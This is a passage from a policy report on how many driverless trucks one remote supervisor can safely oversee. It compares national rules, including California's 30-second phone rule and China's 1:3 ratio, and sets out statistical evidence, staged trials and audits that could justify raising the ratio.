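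| Great Britain: operator licensing planned for 2027 | Not yet settled | Detect and respond to problems | The company needs a license | No |
| California: in force, covers heavy trucks | No, but the company must monitor each truck's status | Immobilize the truck; bring it to a stop | Driver's license; company certification | No |
| Texas: in force, covers heavy trucks | No | Communicate with first responders | None specified | No |
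| China: trial guidelines from 2023 | Trucks should carry a safety operator | Depends on the service | Depends on the service | 1:3, for robotaxis only |

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely approve its maneuvers and switch off its automated driving system.

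Under German law, if a broken-down van blocks the lane and the truck would have to cross a solid line to pass it, the truck stops, proposes a way around the van and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal. If the supervisor specifies a maneuver that would endanger people, the truck must refuse and remain in a minimal risk condition. Aurora and Waymo describe this as a design choice, but in Germany it is a legal duty.

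The supervisor's duties begin when the vehicle sends a signal proposing a maneuver, reporting a fault or indicating that someone should switch off the automated driving system (ADS). This supervision is event-driven, so faults that trigger no signal to the supervisor are left to the truck's own monitoring and to inspections.

A 2022 German ordinance requires technical supervisors to have a degree in a field such as mechanical or electrical engineering, or a state technician's qualification. Interiano told Senator Markey that Aurora's applicants need a basic US driver's license, five years of driving history and a clean record, and that the company has retrained some of its commercially licensed drivers for the job. In Germany, those drivers would also need a technical qualification. A control room would be stronger with both engineers and former truck drivers than with engineers alone, because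 an engineer may understand a failing sensor better, but a truck driver is more likely to notice that a trailer won't make it around a corner.

German law also requires a vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition if it loses its connection to the supervisor. This protects the public from a truck that nobody can contact, but it also causes the surge described earlier for companies whose vehicles stop when they lose contact. A German trucking company therefore has to consider its mobile network as well as its trucks when it plans staffing.

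### Switzerland's real-time monitoring

Switzerland's Ordinance on Automated Driving took effect on March 1, 2025. In *When no one is behind the wheel*, an interview with the leaders of a study for the Federal Roads Office, Sauvain says an operator located in Switzerland must monitor driverless vehicles in real time. The ordinance also provides for targeted help and for temporary manual driving in exceptional situations. The law treats the operator as the driver during manual driving.

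The study sorts remote work into five levels. One person can oversee several vehicles at the monitoring level, but can handle only one at a time when providing assistance or driving remotely. A Swiss control room could therefore assign many vehicles to each person while the vehicles run normally, but it needs enough people to respond when several need help at once. The study's leaders expect bottlenecks as fleets grow and recommend separate roles for operators and dispatchers, clear escalation procedures and spare staff for peaks.

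The researchers tested two vehicles, a delivery vehicle from the Swiss company LOXO and a shuttle from Bern University of Applied Sciences. Operators could steer remotely with a delay of up to 850 milliseconds at no more than 6 kilometers an hour. They could still maneuver at 1,000 to 1,250 milliseconds, but they had to concentrate more.

These results do not apply to a truck on a highway. In 850 milliseconds, a vehicle moves 1.4 meters at 6 kilometers an hour and about 25 meters at 65 miles an hour. The study's leaders said nobody had tested a concept for remote driving at higher speeds.

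The tests better show why a stopped vehicle may need a person's help. In one scenario, the vehicles braked for harmless objects such as branches or plastic bags. An operator then steered around the object or drove over it at less than 1 kilometer an hour. If a truck had no remote controls, the operator would have to resolve the same false alarm by giving the truck advice, or wait for a crew.

Switzerland had no mandatory standard training for operators when the study came out. The study's leaders recommended emergency simulations, a final certification and regular refresher courses, with different content for each level. Without a mandatory standard, operators with the same job title can have very different training at different companies.

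### Britain's licensed operators

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts the main responsibility on a company instead of an individual supervisor. When a vehicle makes a journey with no "user in charge", meaning nobody aboard who is responsible for taking over, a licensed operator must oversee it. The operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. To get a license, it must show that it is of good repute, financially sound and competent.

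The Act can apply to trucks, but the government plans to implement the full framework only in the second half of 2027. An earlier permit scheme covers passenger services, such as driverless taxis and buses, so a freight company cannot use it to start sooner.

The regulations still have to define "detecting a problem", and the Act could lead to quite different ratios of trucks to supervisors depending on that definition. One person can cover many trucks if the operator may rely on the trucks' own alerts. If the operator must also find faults that the trucks miss, it will need periodic checks or more sensors.

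### California's rules for heavy trucks

Until April 28, 2026, California banned driverless vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more from its public roads. Its new rules allow them, but California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to test for 500,000 miles with a driver aboard and then 500,000 miles without one before commercial operation. Up to 400,000 miles of each stage may come from other states if the company supplies the reports that California requires. The rules for supervisors are therefore in force before many trucks can operate under them.

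California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* separates remote assistants, who advise the ADS, from remote drivers, who perform some or all of the driving. The requirements for heavy trucks differ sharply:

| Requirement | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| License | Any valid driver's license | Commercial license standards; valid license for at least three years |
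| State permit | No | Yes |
| Training | Company certification for each type of request | Company certification for each type of driving task |
| Driving record | No specific standard | Limits on violations, injury crashes and drunk driving |
| Hours | No specific limit | Truck drivers' hours-of-service rules |
| Drug and alcohol testing program | Not required | Required |

The lighter requirements for assistants make sense if the ADS always drives safely without them, but less so if an assistant has to tell a truck whether a school bus's signals are active. A wrong answer can endanger people even though the assistant isn't driving. The clearest gap is that a company must describe how it will reduce fatigue among remote drivers, but the section on assistants doesn't require this. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, and no California rule limits how much of that time they may spend answering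 requests from trucks.

Heavy Duty Trucking reported that an earlier draft would have applied test-driver requirements, including a license for the type of vehicle, to assistants as well. San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, supported individual permits for both remote drivers and assistants, but the adopted rules require permits only for remote drivers.

Both kinds of remote staff must be able to immobilize a vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. This helps if a truck is heading toward a fire scene, but on a highway it could leave the truck standing in a traffic lane. Aurora's specialists can only advise, so it is unclear whether they meet this requirement. California's definition of an assistant includes alerting the ADS that it needs to reach a minimal risk condition, so a stop command carried out by the ADS may be enough. If the ADS could reject that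 command, however, the assistant probably would not have the required ability.

The company must continuously monitor each vehicle's status and its two-way connection, using a redundant network. Software can do this, so the rule does not require a person to watch every truck.

### The 30-second telephone rule

In California, a company running heavy trucks must staff a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever the trucks are on public roads, and someone aware of the truck's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Lighter vehicles must also have a two-way voice device that reaches remote staff just as quickly. The emergency-response provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

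The San Francisco power failure shows why such a limit is needed. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times during the power failure. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

A time limit on answering calls affects the number of trucks per supervisor even if the law sets no ratio. In the earlier example, 100 trucks produce enough requests to keep 2.5 people busy. If calls from officials joined the same queue and also took three minutes each, about 9% of them would wait more than 30 seconds with five supervisors on duty, about 3% with six, and 0.2% with eight. The telephone rule could therefore lower the ratio from 1:20 to about 1:12, unless the company kept separate staff for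 the phone. Those staff would need access to the truck's cameras and location, because only taking a message would not meet the rule.

Approving a detour can also take longer in California. If a detour might break a height, length or weight limit, the company must make sure the truck can park legally while somebody checks whether it can use the road. A supervisor may not choose an alternate route using only a commercial mapping program that ignores truck restrictions. A truck may take an alternate route only when it has to keep moving for safety, not to deliver its load on time. These rules address the risk of low bridges that the ADS may not detect by itself, but a supervisor who might have approved a detour in one minute may now need ten.

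California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that heavy driverless trucks must still stop at weigh stations. During an inspection, remote staff must follow the officer's commands and may not move the truck until the officer tells them to. A route with several weigh stations could therefore take more supervisor time in California than one of the same length in Texas, where trucks with a valid inspection can bypass them.

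### Texas and the federal rules

Texas law matters most in practice because Aurora's first driverless route and much of its network are there. A 2025 law requires companies to get authorization from the state's motor vehicle department before running driverless vehicles commercially, whether they carry freight or passengers. The requirement has applied since May 28, 2026.

The company must state that its vehicles can follow traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition if the ADS can no longer drive. It must also give first responders a plan that explains how to contact a fleet support specialist, who must be available whenever the vehicle operates. The law does not set a response time, qualifications or a ratio of specialists to trucks. One specialist could in principle satisfy the staffing rule for 200 trucks, although the state can restrict or withdraw an authorization if the vehicles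 endanger the public.

Federal rules govern trucks that cross state lines, but they were written for drivers. The limits on hours apply to people who drive, and a remote assistant who only advises the ADS does not drive. In a 2023 notice, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration asked whether it should oversee remote assistants' training and fitness. It also asked whether to limit their hours or the number of vehicles one person is responsible for at a time.

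The agency was still developing its proposals when Lockridge reported on its plans in September 2026. Federal rules therefore set no supervision ratio for a driverless truck traveling from Texas to Arizona, and they limit its supervisor's working hours only if the job includes driving.

### China's one-to-three rule

China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines for automated transport services in December 2023. They allow fully automated taxis to use remote safety operators in designated areas if the city government agrees. They require at least one remote operator for every three vehicles.

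China's 1:3 ratio for taxis does not apply to freight. The guidelines say that automated trucks should, in principle, carry a safety operator, so being outside the taxi rule does not by itself allow trucks to exceed that ratio.

The guidelines' ratio of cars to remote operators suits early robotaxi services, in which an operator may need to watch each car closely. The ratio does not depend on how often the cars request help, so a company that improves its software still cannot assign more cars to each operator.

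### After the Markey inquiry

Senator Markey's inquiry relied on voluntary answers, and all seven companies withheld how often their vehicles receive help. California's rules require companies to give a regulator some of the information he asked for. The safety case that a company submits for commercial operation must describe response times and the average and maximum delay between its vehicles and remote assistants. It must also explain how the company assigns requests and decides how many assistants to have available at a given time.

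These rules were not a response to the inquiry, since their last comment period opened on January 21, 2026, about two weeks before Markey sent his letter, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. They apply only in California. Congress could pass a law to obtain comparable figures nationwide, or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) could order companies to report them. NHTSA's existing order requires companies to report crashes, but not routine counts of remote assistance.

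Markey was also concerned about where remote staff work. Aurora's specialists all work in the United States, while Waymo also has agents abroad. California requires assistants to hold a driver's license, but the Department of Motor Vehicles confirmed to the California State Assembly committee that a foreign license counts. Switzerland requires operators to work inside the country, which makes it easier for its authorities to inspect the control room and question staff after a crash. The rule doesn't ensure that staff know the road, since an operator in Geneva may be as unfamiliar with a mountain pass as one overseas.

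California also no longer collects data on disengagements, which Goodall used as a substitute for requests in his estimate of national staffing. Companies now report immobilizations, in which a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. They must state how long the vehicle stood there and whether several of their vehicles were immobilized at once.

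Counting immobilized trucks will reveal some surges in a truck control room, but not most delays. A truck that waits an hour on the shoulder for an answer does not count as immobilized, nor does one that stops in a lane and leaves after receiving advice. To judge staffing, a regulator also needs the waiting times for those trucks.

### A fixed ratio or a performance requirement

The best argument for a fixed ratio is that an inspector can check it quickly. If the law allows ten trucks per supervisor and 60 trucks are on the road, at least six supervisors must be working. A company with only five cannot use a favorable simulation to excuse the shortfall, and a small regulator can enforce the rule without experts in queueing theory.

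To work, a legal limit on trucks per supervisor must count only trucks in operation and people who are at their desks and qualified to answer alerts. Otherwise, a company could meet the limit by counting managers and people on lunch breaks.

Even a well-defined ratio can require too many supervisors or too few. For the example fleet of 100 trucks, China's taxi ratio would require 34 supervisors to do the work of 2.5. They would be busy about 7% of the time, which is expensive and could leave them bored. A limit of one supervisor per 20 trucks would require only five, which is enough on an ordinary day. But the storm in the earlier example created enough work for 8.2 supervisors, so a company with five would comply with the law while its queue grew.

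A performance requirement avoids this by regulating the result. It might require supervisors to answer urgent requests within 30 seconds and others within five minutes. A company whose trucks rarely need help could then employ fewer supervisors, and a company on a difficult route would need more. Companies would also have a reason to reduce requests and make the remaining ones easier to answer.

However, the result depends on how the rule measures performance. Suppose it requires supervisors to answer 99% of each week's requests within five minutes. If a closure stops 30 trucks at once, 20 of them wait six to 15 minutes for one of the five supervisors. The fleet sends about 8,400 requests that week, so those 20 are 0.24% of the total and the company still passes. Measuring the busiest ten minutes would reveal the long waits.

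A time limit can also encourage agents to hurry. An agent meets the target by wrongly saying within five seconds that a school bus has no active signals, but may miss it by asking a colleague. The requirement therefore has to cover accuracy as well as speed, and accuracy is harder to inspect because somebody must review the recordings. If the company chooses which recordings to review, the regulator may see only the good answers.

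California does not set a ratio of trucks to supervisors, and it sets a response time only for calls from emergency officials. It asks each company to explain how it decides on staffing. This lets companies adapt staffing to their technology, but the explanation does not prove that enough people are on duty at all hours. If the state finds a problem, it can reduce a company's fleet, hours or operating area, but it may not find the problem until trucks have blocked traffic.

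A better rule would combine a limit on trucks per supervisor with performance targets. A regulator could approve the limit for each company and route, and require the company to meet response and accuracy targets while staying within it. Inspectors could check the limit on any night by counting people and trucks, and the targets would require extra staff in a storm. Small fleets would also need at least two people on duty, so that one could take a break or stay on the phone with the police.

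An earlier draft of California's rules would have required manufacturers to assess the maximum number of vehicles per remote supervisor and describe it to the department, Heavy Duty Trucking reported. The limit could have varied with each company's technology and still been easy to inspect. But because companies would have proposed their own limits, the regulator would have needed evidence that those limits were based on testing rather than convenience.

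## What evidence would justify more trucks per supervisor

Suppose a company runs 100 driverless trucks on one route and wants to go from ten supervisors on duty to five, or from 10 trucks per supervisor to 20. At the request rate and handling time of the earlier 100-truck example, supervisors would be busy 50% of the time instead of 25%, but the share of requests that have to wait would rise from about one in 3,500 to about one in eight. If a closure stopped 30 trucks at once, ten supervisors could handle all the requests in nine minutes, while five would need 18.

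A good record at 1:10 is weak evidence for 1:20. With ten supervisors, one was almost always free, so the record contains few cases of a truck waiting for a supervisor or a supervisor hurrying because other trucks were waiting. These cases become routine at 1:20, and the company has to test them before it relies on the new ratio.

### Five claims about one route

The company's safety case needs to support five claims. The pass marks below are examples, and a route with long bridges or narrow shoulders might need stricter ones.

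| Claim | Test | Example of a pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks are safe while they wait | Inject faults and withhold the supervisor's answer, including on bridges and in work zones | No truck stops in a lane if it could have reached a shoulder |
| Supervisors answer urgent requests in time | Time every urgent request, in operation and in drills | 99% within 30 seconds |
| Answers stay accurate | Compare recorded answers with what the truck's sensors showed later; add test questions with known answers | Fewer than one unsafe answer in 10,000 |
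| Surges stay contained | Send requests from 30 trucks at once in a drill | All 30 have a correct answer within 15 minutes |
| Crews recover stopped trucks | Time each recovery from the stop until the truck leaves | No slower than at 1:10 |

The other four claims depend on the first. If trucks are unsafe while they wait, the company needs a supervisor free for almost every request, which rules out 1:20 for this fleet. *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a British study (Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues, 2021), says that remote assistance should not be time-critical and suggests that regulators could require evidence that a vehicle can carry out a maneuver such as an emergency stop when the network fails. A truck whose supervisor is busy is in the same position as one that has lost its connection, so the same tests apply to both.

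To answer 99% of urgent requests within 30 seconds, supervisors must be able to put a routine request on hold. If urgent requests only moved to the front of the queue, about 6% would wait longer than 30 seconds. This is because, with five supervisors, all of them are busy 13% of the time, and the first to finish takes another 36 seconds on average. The drills should check that supervisors return to the routine request and remember what the truck needed.

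Recovering trucks also takes supervisors' time. If trips last four hours and one in 20 needs help on site, the fleet has 1.25 recoveries an hour. If a supervisor spends 20 minutes on each, talking to the police and the crew, the share of requests that wait rises from 13% to about 22%. The company should therefore include recoveries when it tests the ratio. It also needs to define when a truck counts as stopped. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium has published a classification of stopped conditions that companies could share (AVSC, 2025).

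### What the standards ask for

UL 4600 is a safety standard for products that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced that the third edition extends the standard to trucks, adds requirements on what a vehicle does after an incident, and defines safety performance indicators more precisely. Such an indicator measures whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For a supervision ratio, one indicator could be the share of urgent requests answered within 30 seconds.

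A safety case for a fleet covers thousands of questions, according to UL Standards & Engagement. It describes how each part of the system responds, the timing assumptions, the supporting evidence and the remaining risk. Changing the number of trucks per supervisor affects the timing assumptions most. If an argument depends on a supervisor responding to a stopped truck within a minute, the company has to recheck it before halving the number of supervisors.

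According to UL, the standard defines no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk, so it does not establish whether the company's 1:20 ratio is acceptable. Two companies could both conform to it with very different ratios. Outsiders might not learn why, because the standard does not require a developer to publish its safety case. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an assessment report covers how far the developer conforms but leaves out the contents of the safety case.

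Safety cases may soon become compulsory for automated trucks in the United States. The BUILD America 250 Act, a bill in Congress, would require manufacturers to show that an automated truck is at least as safe as one without an automated driving system (ADS). Because that comparison covers the whole truck, a fleet could pass it by driving well even if its control room was understaffed.

The remote-assistance practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023) is narrower. It gives examples of what might trigger a request, lists data that a vehicle might send and suggests training for assistants. In August 2026 the consortium added a practice on assistants' training, qualification and assessment, and on human factors that affect their performance (AVSC, 2026). This newer practice is directly relevant to the claim about accurate answers.

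According to AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, AVSC's 2023 best practice treats remote assistance as "non-safety critical" because the vehicle remains fully responsible for driving safely. On this view, the number of trucks per supervisor is mainly a business decision. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told AutoVision News that frequent calls for help might be a concern for cost but not for safety. He thought the danger was a vehicle that fails to call when it should and "is driving confused without realizing it".

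In the Austin school-bus case, the car requested help, but Koopman (2026) describes the remote assistant as having triggered the incident. A company that wants to double the number of trucks per supervisor should therefore first have to show that its supervisors' answers will stay accurate.

Conforming to the AVSC practice is a reasonable minimum. However, SAE Update (2024) reports that all the consortium's members must agree before it publishes a practice, so a single company can block a demanding requirement. Interiano says Aurora led the effort to define remote assistance and that its program conforms to the result. A regulator can learn from this which procedures Aurora follows, but not how many trucks its specialists can handle.

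### Testing the workload or the result

Rudin and colleagues describe two ways to set a ratio. One is based on the supervisor's workload. A study they cite, on whether one human could supervise a swarm of 100 robots, divided workload into cognitive, physical, visual, auditory and speech components. With this method, the company measures how often each component exceeds what a person can manage, then lowers the ratio until overload is acceptably rare. The acceptable frequency depends on the harm that could happen during an overload.

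Measuring each component of workload separately helps because a supervisor can be overloaded in one and idle in another, which an average score would not show. For example, a supervisor on the phone with a police officer can still look at a video but cannot take a second call.

In the outcome-based method, the company proposes a ratio of trucks to supervisors, runs the whole operation at that ratio in all the conditions it expects, and checks whether anything fails. The Federal Aviation Administration uses this approach for commercial drones. According to Rudin and colleagues, an applicant must test 13 categories, including flight distance, route complexity, weather and the number of aircraft per pilot. The agency does not set the ratio or ask how the applicant arrived at it. If nothing fails in the tests, the applicant may operate at the ratio it proposed.

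| | Workload-based | Outcome-based |
|---|---|---|
| What the company measures | How often a supervisor is overloaded | Whether the operation fails at the proposed ratio |
| Main strength | Explains why a ratio is too high, before anything goes wrong | Tests trucks, software and people together |
| Main weakness | Needs a judgment about how much overload is safe | Can miss rare failures |

FAA (2024) sets the criteria for Wing's Hummingbird, a package drone for which the company proposed up to 20 aircraft per pilot. FAA (2022) describes the same maximum for a Flirtey drone. These ratios match the one proposed here, but the Hummingbird weighs about 15 pounds at takeoff, while a loaded tractor-trailer can weigh 80,000 pounds. The FAA's method is worth copying, but trucks need far more testing because they can do much more harm.

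Rudin and colleagues suggest that an operator could also raise the number of trucks per supervisor step by step until failures appear, then work near that limit. This experiment is better suited to a simulator than to a highway, where the first failure might injure somebody. Working near the limit also leaves little spare capacity for a storm or an absent colleague. If failures start at 1:25 in simulation, for instance, that is an argument against 1:20 on a route with frequent surges.

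### What nurse staffing shows

Hospitals have studied whether staff get worse results when they look after more patients. One study that Rudin and colleagues cite compared ratios from four to eight patients per nurse. Mortality fell and costs rose as the number of patients per nurse decreased.

Another cited study measured nurses' workload in intensive care with a points system. Patients' survival dropped significantly when the workload was above 52 points, while a workload below 40 was associated with better survival. This result is more useful for a control room because it is based on the amount of work and not just the number of patients, and ten trucks in a storm can need more help than 50 on a clear day.

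The studies support the idea that outcomes can worsen as workload grows, even when skilled people do the work. Neither study shows how many trucks one person can supervise. Patients depend on continuing care, whereas a truck should be able to wait safely by itself. The sickest patients also tend to need the most treatment, so illness could explain part of the link between workload and survival unless the researchers fully adjusted for it.

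Rudin and colleagues conclude that workload may serve as a substitute for outcomes. A company can measure workload every hour, while serious outcomes may take years to accumulate. For workload to be a useful substitute, the company should grade a sample of supervisors' answers and compare the grades with how busy each supervisor was in the ten minutes before answering. If grades drop once workload passes a certain level, the company should set the number of trucks per supervisor to keep workload below that level.

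### Metrics that give early warning

Rudin and colleagues propose ten metrics for operations centers, but did not design them to test the number of trucks per supervisor. Only some of the metrics would promptly show that supervisors have too many trucks.

| Metric | Early sign of a bad ratio? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Response time for stopped vehicles | Yes | Waits grow before anything worse happens |
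| Time to put an avoidance area in place | Yes | Busy staff postpone work that no truck has requested |
| Vehicles entering avoidance areas | Sometimes | Staff may mark a closure too late, but the ADS may also be at fault |
| Repeated incidents from a known problem | Within weeks | Staff may have no time to follow up |
| Disruptions to emergency responders | Sometimes | Officers wait when staff are busy, but such encounters are rare |
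| Minimal risk maneuvers ordered remotely | Unclear | Overloaded staff may order fewer because they notice less |
| Visits by recovery crews | Rarely | Most result from faults in the truck |
| Collisions soon after remote assistance | No | They are too rare, and the harm has already happened |
| Operations center downtime | No | It measures outages |
| Fleet downtime | No | It has too many other causes |

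Response time is the best of the ten for this purpose. In the 100-truck example, about 30 requests a day would wait more than two minutes at 1:20, and almost none would at 1:10, so one day is enough to see the change. Rudin and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of response times instead of only counting stops longer than two minutes. Their metric covers stops in the roadway, and a trucking company should add stops on the shoulder.

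They also recommend dividing the figures by miles, fleet size or number of operators. Dividing by the number of operators would be misleading when judging a change in the number of trucks per supervisor. If each supervisor has twice as many trucks, each will also have about twice as many stopped trucks, even if every truck performs as well as before. Miles and requests are better denominators.

None of the ten tracks whether answers are correct or whether alerts go unnoticed. UC Davis' *Human-Centered Safety Metrics for Autonomous Trucks* partly fills this gap by proposing the frequency of unacknowledged alerts as a metric. A rise in that frequency after a change in the number of trucks per supervisor would be an early and easily obtained warning.

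Rudin and colleagues deliberately leave the number of requests off their list. A company whose trucks request permission before crossing a double yellow line will have more requests than one whose otherwise identical trucks cross without asking, but the first company's operation may be safer.

### How many correct answers are enough

If each answer has a probability p of being unsafe, and answers are independent, the chance of n requests without an unsafe answer is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest p that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

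(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n requests with no unsafe answer, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. A limit of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 requests, or 600 hours at 50 requests an hour. If reviewers find an unsafe answer, the trial has to be longer:

| Unsafe answers found | Requests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Time at 50 requests an hour |
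|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 600 hours |
| 1 | 47,400 | 950 hours |
| 2 | 63,000 | 1,260 hours |
| 3 | 77,500 | 1,550 hours |

A team that answers one in 20,000 requests unsafely, half the limit, still has a 78% chance of failing the shortest trial, which requires 30,000 requests without an unsafe answer. The company should therefore plan for a longer trial from the start.

A limit of one unsafe answer in 10,000 is also less strict than it sounds. At 50 requests an hour, it allows about one unsafe answer every eight days. To show that unsafe answers happen less than once a year, the company would need to handle 1.3 million requests without one, which would take three years. It therefore also needs safeguards that keep an unsafe answer from causing a crash, such as a second opinion before a truck passes a school bus.

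A sample of 30,000 requests can be weaker evidence than its size suggests. If reviewers recognize only half of all unsafe answers, finding none shows only that the rate is below one in 5,000. If requests come in groups of five about the same closure, the sample contains only 6,000 separate situations. If only 1% of requests involve something like a school bus or a police officer's signals, the sample has 300 of them, and finding no errors in those shows only that their error rate is below one in 100.

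The company can fill the last gap in the evidence by testing supervisors on recorded scenes with known answers. With five desks staffed around the clock, it has about 20 supervisors. If each answers 150 questions and none of the 3,000 answers is wrong, that puts the error rate on such scenes below one in 1,000. At a minute per question, the test takes each person two and a half hours. Supervisors should get the questions during normal shifts, mixed with ordinary work, while colleagues cover the real requests, because people who know they are being tested are likely to be more careful.

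Counting smaller mistakes is a faster way to compare the two ratios. Suppose that at 1:10, supervisors approve 1% of detour requests without checking the trailer's path. An 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5% at the other ratio requires about 7,700 requests at each ratio, which is less than a week of work at each. The comparison is useful only if these small mistakes resemble the ones that lead to dangerous answers.

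A sample from ordinary days provides little evidence about surges. If a serious surge happens once a month on average, a 600-hour trial has a 43% chance of including none. Under the 3/n rule, showing that supervisors mishandle fewer than one surge in ten takes 30 surges without a failure. Waiting for 30 surges would take about two and a half years, while drills can provide them within weeks.

### Why crash records cannot settle it

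Fatal crashes matter most, but they are too rare to use for judging a ratio of trucks to supervisors. Fong puts deaths related to trucking in the United States at more than 5,000 a year. Federal estimates put large-truck travel at roughly 330 billion miles a year, so there are about 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 200 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than that.

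| What the company wants to show | Evidence needed without a single failure | Time for 100 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 requests | 25 days |
| Deaths no more frequent than for trucks in general | 200 million miles | About 3.5 years |

The second row is for 100 trucks that all drive at 65 miles an hour without stopping, so a real fleet of that size would take longer. Fatal crashes are somewhat rarer than deaths, because one crash can kill several people, and interstates are safer per mile than most other roads. A fair benchmark for a highway fleet would therefore require even more miles. The company would have replaced its software many times before the trucks had driven that far.

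Aurora has reported more than 500,000 driverless miles. Even if none of them included a fatal crash, the upper bound on the death rate would be 600 per 100 million miles, about 400 times the national rate. The bound is this high because the distance is far too short to show whether the trucks are dangerous. Crashes with minor damage are more common, so they can show a difference sooner, but only if the company compares its crash rate with that of human-driven trucks on similar roads.

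A much longer record would still not establish a ratio, because Aurora has not published how many trucks each specialist covered during those miles. To provide evidence about supervision, Aurora would have to break down the miles by number of trucks per specialist and publish them with response times and the number of trucks that had an observer.

### Raising the ratio in stages

The company can limit the danger by removing supervisors a few at a time. For the 100-truck route, the stages might look like this:

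| Stage | Supervisors answering requests | Ratio | Share of requests that wait | Time to answer 30 trucks at a closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 1:10 | 0.03% | 9 minutes |
| 1 | 8 | 1:12.5 | 0.5% | 12 minutes |
| 2 | 6 | 1:17 | 5% | 15 minutes |
| 3 | 5 | 1:20 | 13% | 18 minutes |

The waiting figures come from the Erlang C formula, so each stage also tests the formula. If the company expected 5% of requests to wait in stage 2 and 10% do, at least one of its assumptions is wrong and it should not go on to stage 3. Requests may cluster more than the company assumed, or supervisors may take longer to handle each request when they have more trucks.

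Supervisors taken off answering requests for the trial should stay in the control room, where they can review recordings and start answering requests again within a minute if something goes wrong. The company saves no labor until the trial ends, which removes a reason to hurry through it.

Before each stage, engineers should inject faults into trucks on a test track and leave the trucks' alerts unanswered for as long as they would likely have to wait at the new ratio. In stage 3, that is at least 15 minutes, which is how long the last five trucks at a closure would wait. The tests should include faults that make other faults worse, such as a weak battery in a truck that has to keep its warning lights on while it waits.

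Surge drills can run in a simulator with recorded scenes while another team handles the real trucks. The company should hold some drills without notice, some before dawn and some late in a 12-hour shift, since laboratory experiments have mostly tested rested people in short sessions. In the last stage, a closure gives five supervisors 18 minutes of work, which exceeds the example pass mark of 15 minutes. They can pass only by grouping the requests and sending one answer to several trucks, so the drill should also include a truck that looks like the others but needs a different answer.

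Each live stage should last long enough to include nights, weekends and bad weather. At 25 days each, three stages take 75 days if no reviewer finds an unsafe answer. Trucks that send fewer requests make a higher ratio easier to run, but they take longer to produce the evidence for it. If each truck sends a request only every ten hours, 100 trucks need 3,000 hours, or about four months, to produce 30,000 requests.

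The company should write its stopping rules before the trial begins, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad result:

| What happens | What the company does |
|---|---|
| An unsafe answer causes a truck to move, or a crash follows remote assistance | Returns to the previous stage at once and investigates |
| An urgent request goes unanswered for two minutes | Returns to the previous stage until it has found the cause |
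| Waits exceed the forecast for two days in a row | Stays at the current stage and recalculates the number of supervisors |
| Forecasters expect a storm, or engineers install major new software | Returns to 1:10 temporarily |

The company should also set the length of each trial in advance. A team whose true rate is exactly one unsafe answer in 10,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 requests without one. If the company restarts the count after every failure, that team has about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The company should restart only after a real change in training, software or staffing, and should report the failed attempts along with the successful one.

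The company has to be able to return to 1:10 after the trial. In the earlier storm, the trucks produced enough work for 8.2 people, which the ten supervisors at 1:10 could handle but the five at 1:20 could not. A company that dismisses the other five as soon as it reaches 1:20 cannot quickly return to 1:10. It could instead keep some of them as inspectors or trend reviewers and keep their training current, or approve 1:20 only for hours when the forecast is good.

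### What Waymo's audits established

Independent audits could give regulators and the public more confidence in a company's tests. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing its remote assistance program and its process for managing safety cases. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance site, examined training and daily practice, and confirmed that the program followed the AVSC remote-assistance practice.

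TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety-case process by reading its policies and interviewing its staff. It found that the process followed AVSC's guidance on assessing safety cases and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for such cases. The audit is stronger evidence than a company's own statement that it follows good practice. But the announcement is Waymo's account of the audit, and it includes no supervision ratio, response times or error rate.

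A company can follow a practice and still lack enough capacity. During the San Francisco power failure a month later, a call from dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold, although Waymo (2024) had also reported that TÜV SÜD reviewed its program for first responders against industry best practices.

TÜV SÜD may still have been right, because a company can train its agents well and follow every recommended procedure yet have too few people for a citywide failure. Waymo's audits did not measure a ratio of vehicles to agents, and even if they had, a ratio for robotaxis would be weak evidence for trucks.

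An audit of the ratio of trucks to supervisors would need different evidence. Besides counting trucks and supervisors on an unannounced visit, the auditor could take response times from the logs, select the recordings to review and decide when to start a surge drill. The consortium's guidance on assessing safety cases, AVSC (2025), already includes looking for gaps and evaluating uncertainty. For a ratio, the assessor would need to state the route, the software release and the number of requests and surges behind the result, so that nobody applies a spring result from the Dallas to Houston route to the Fort Worth to Phoenix route in a summer storm.
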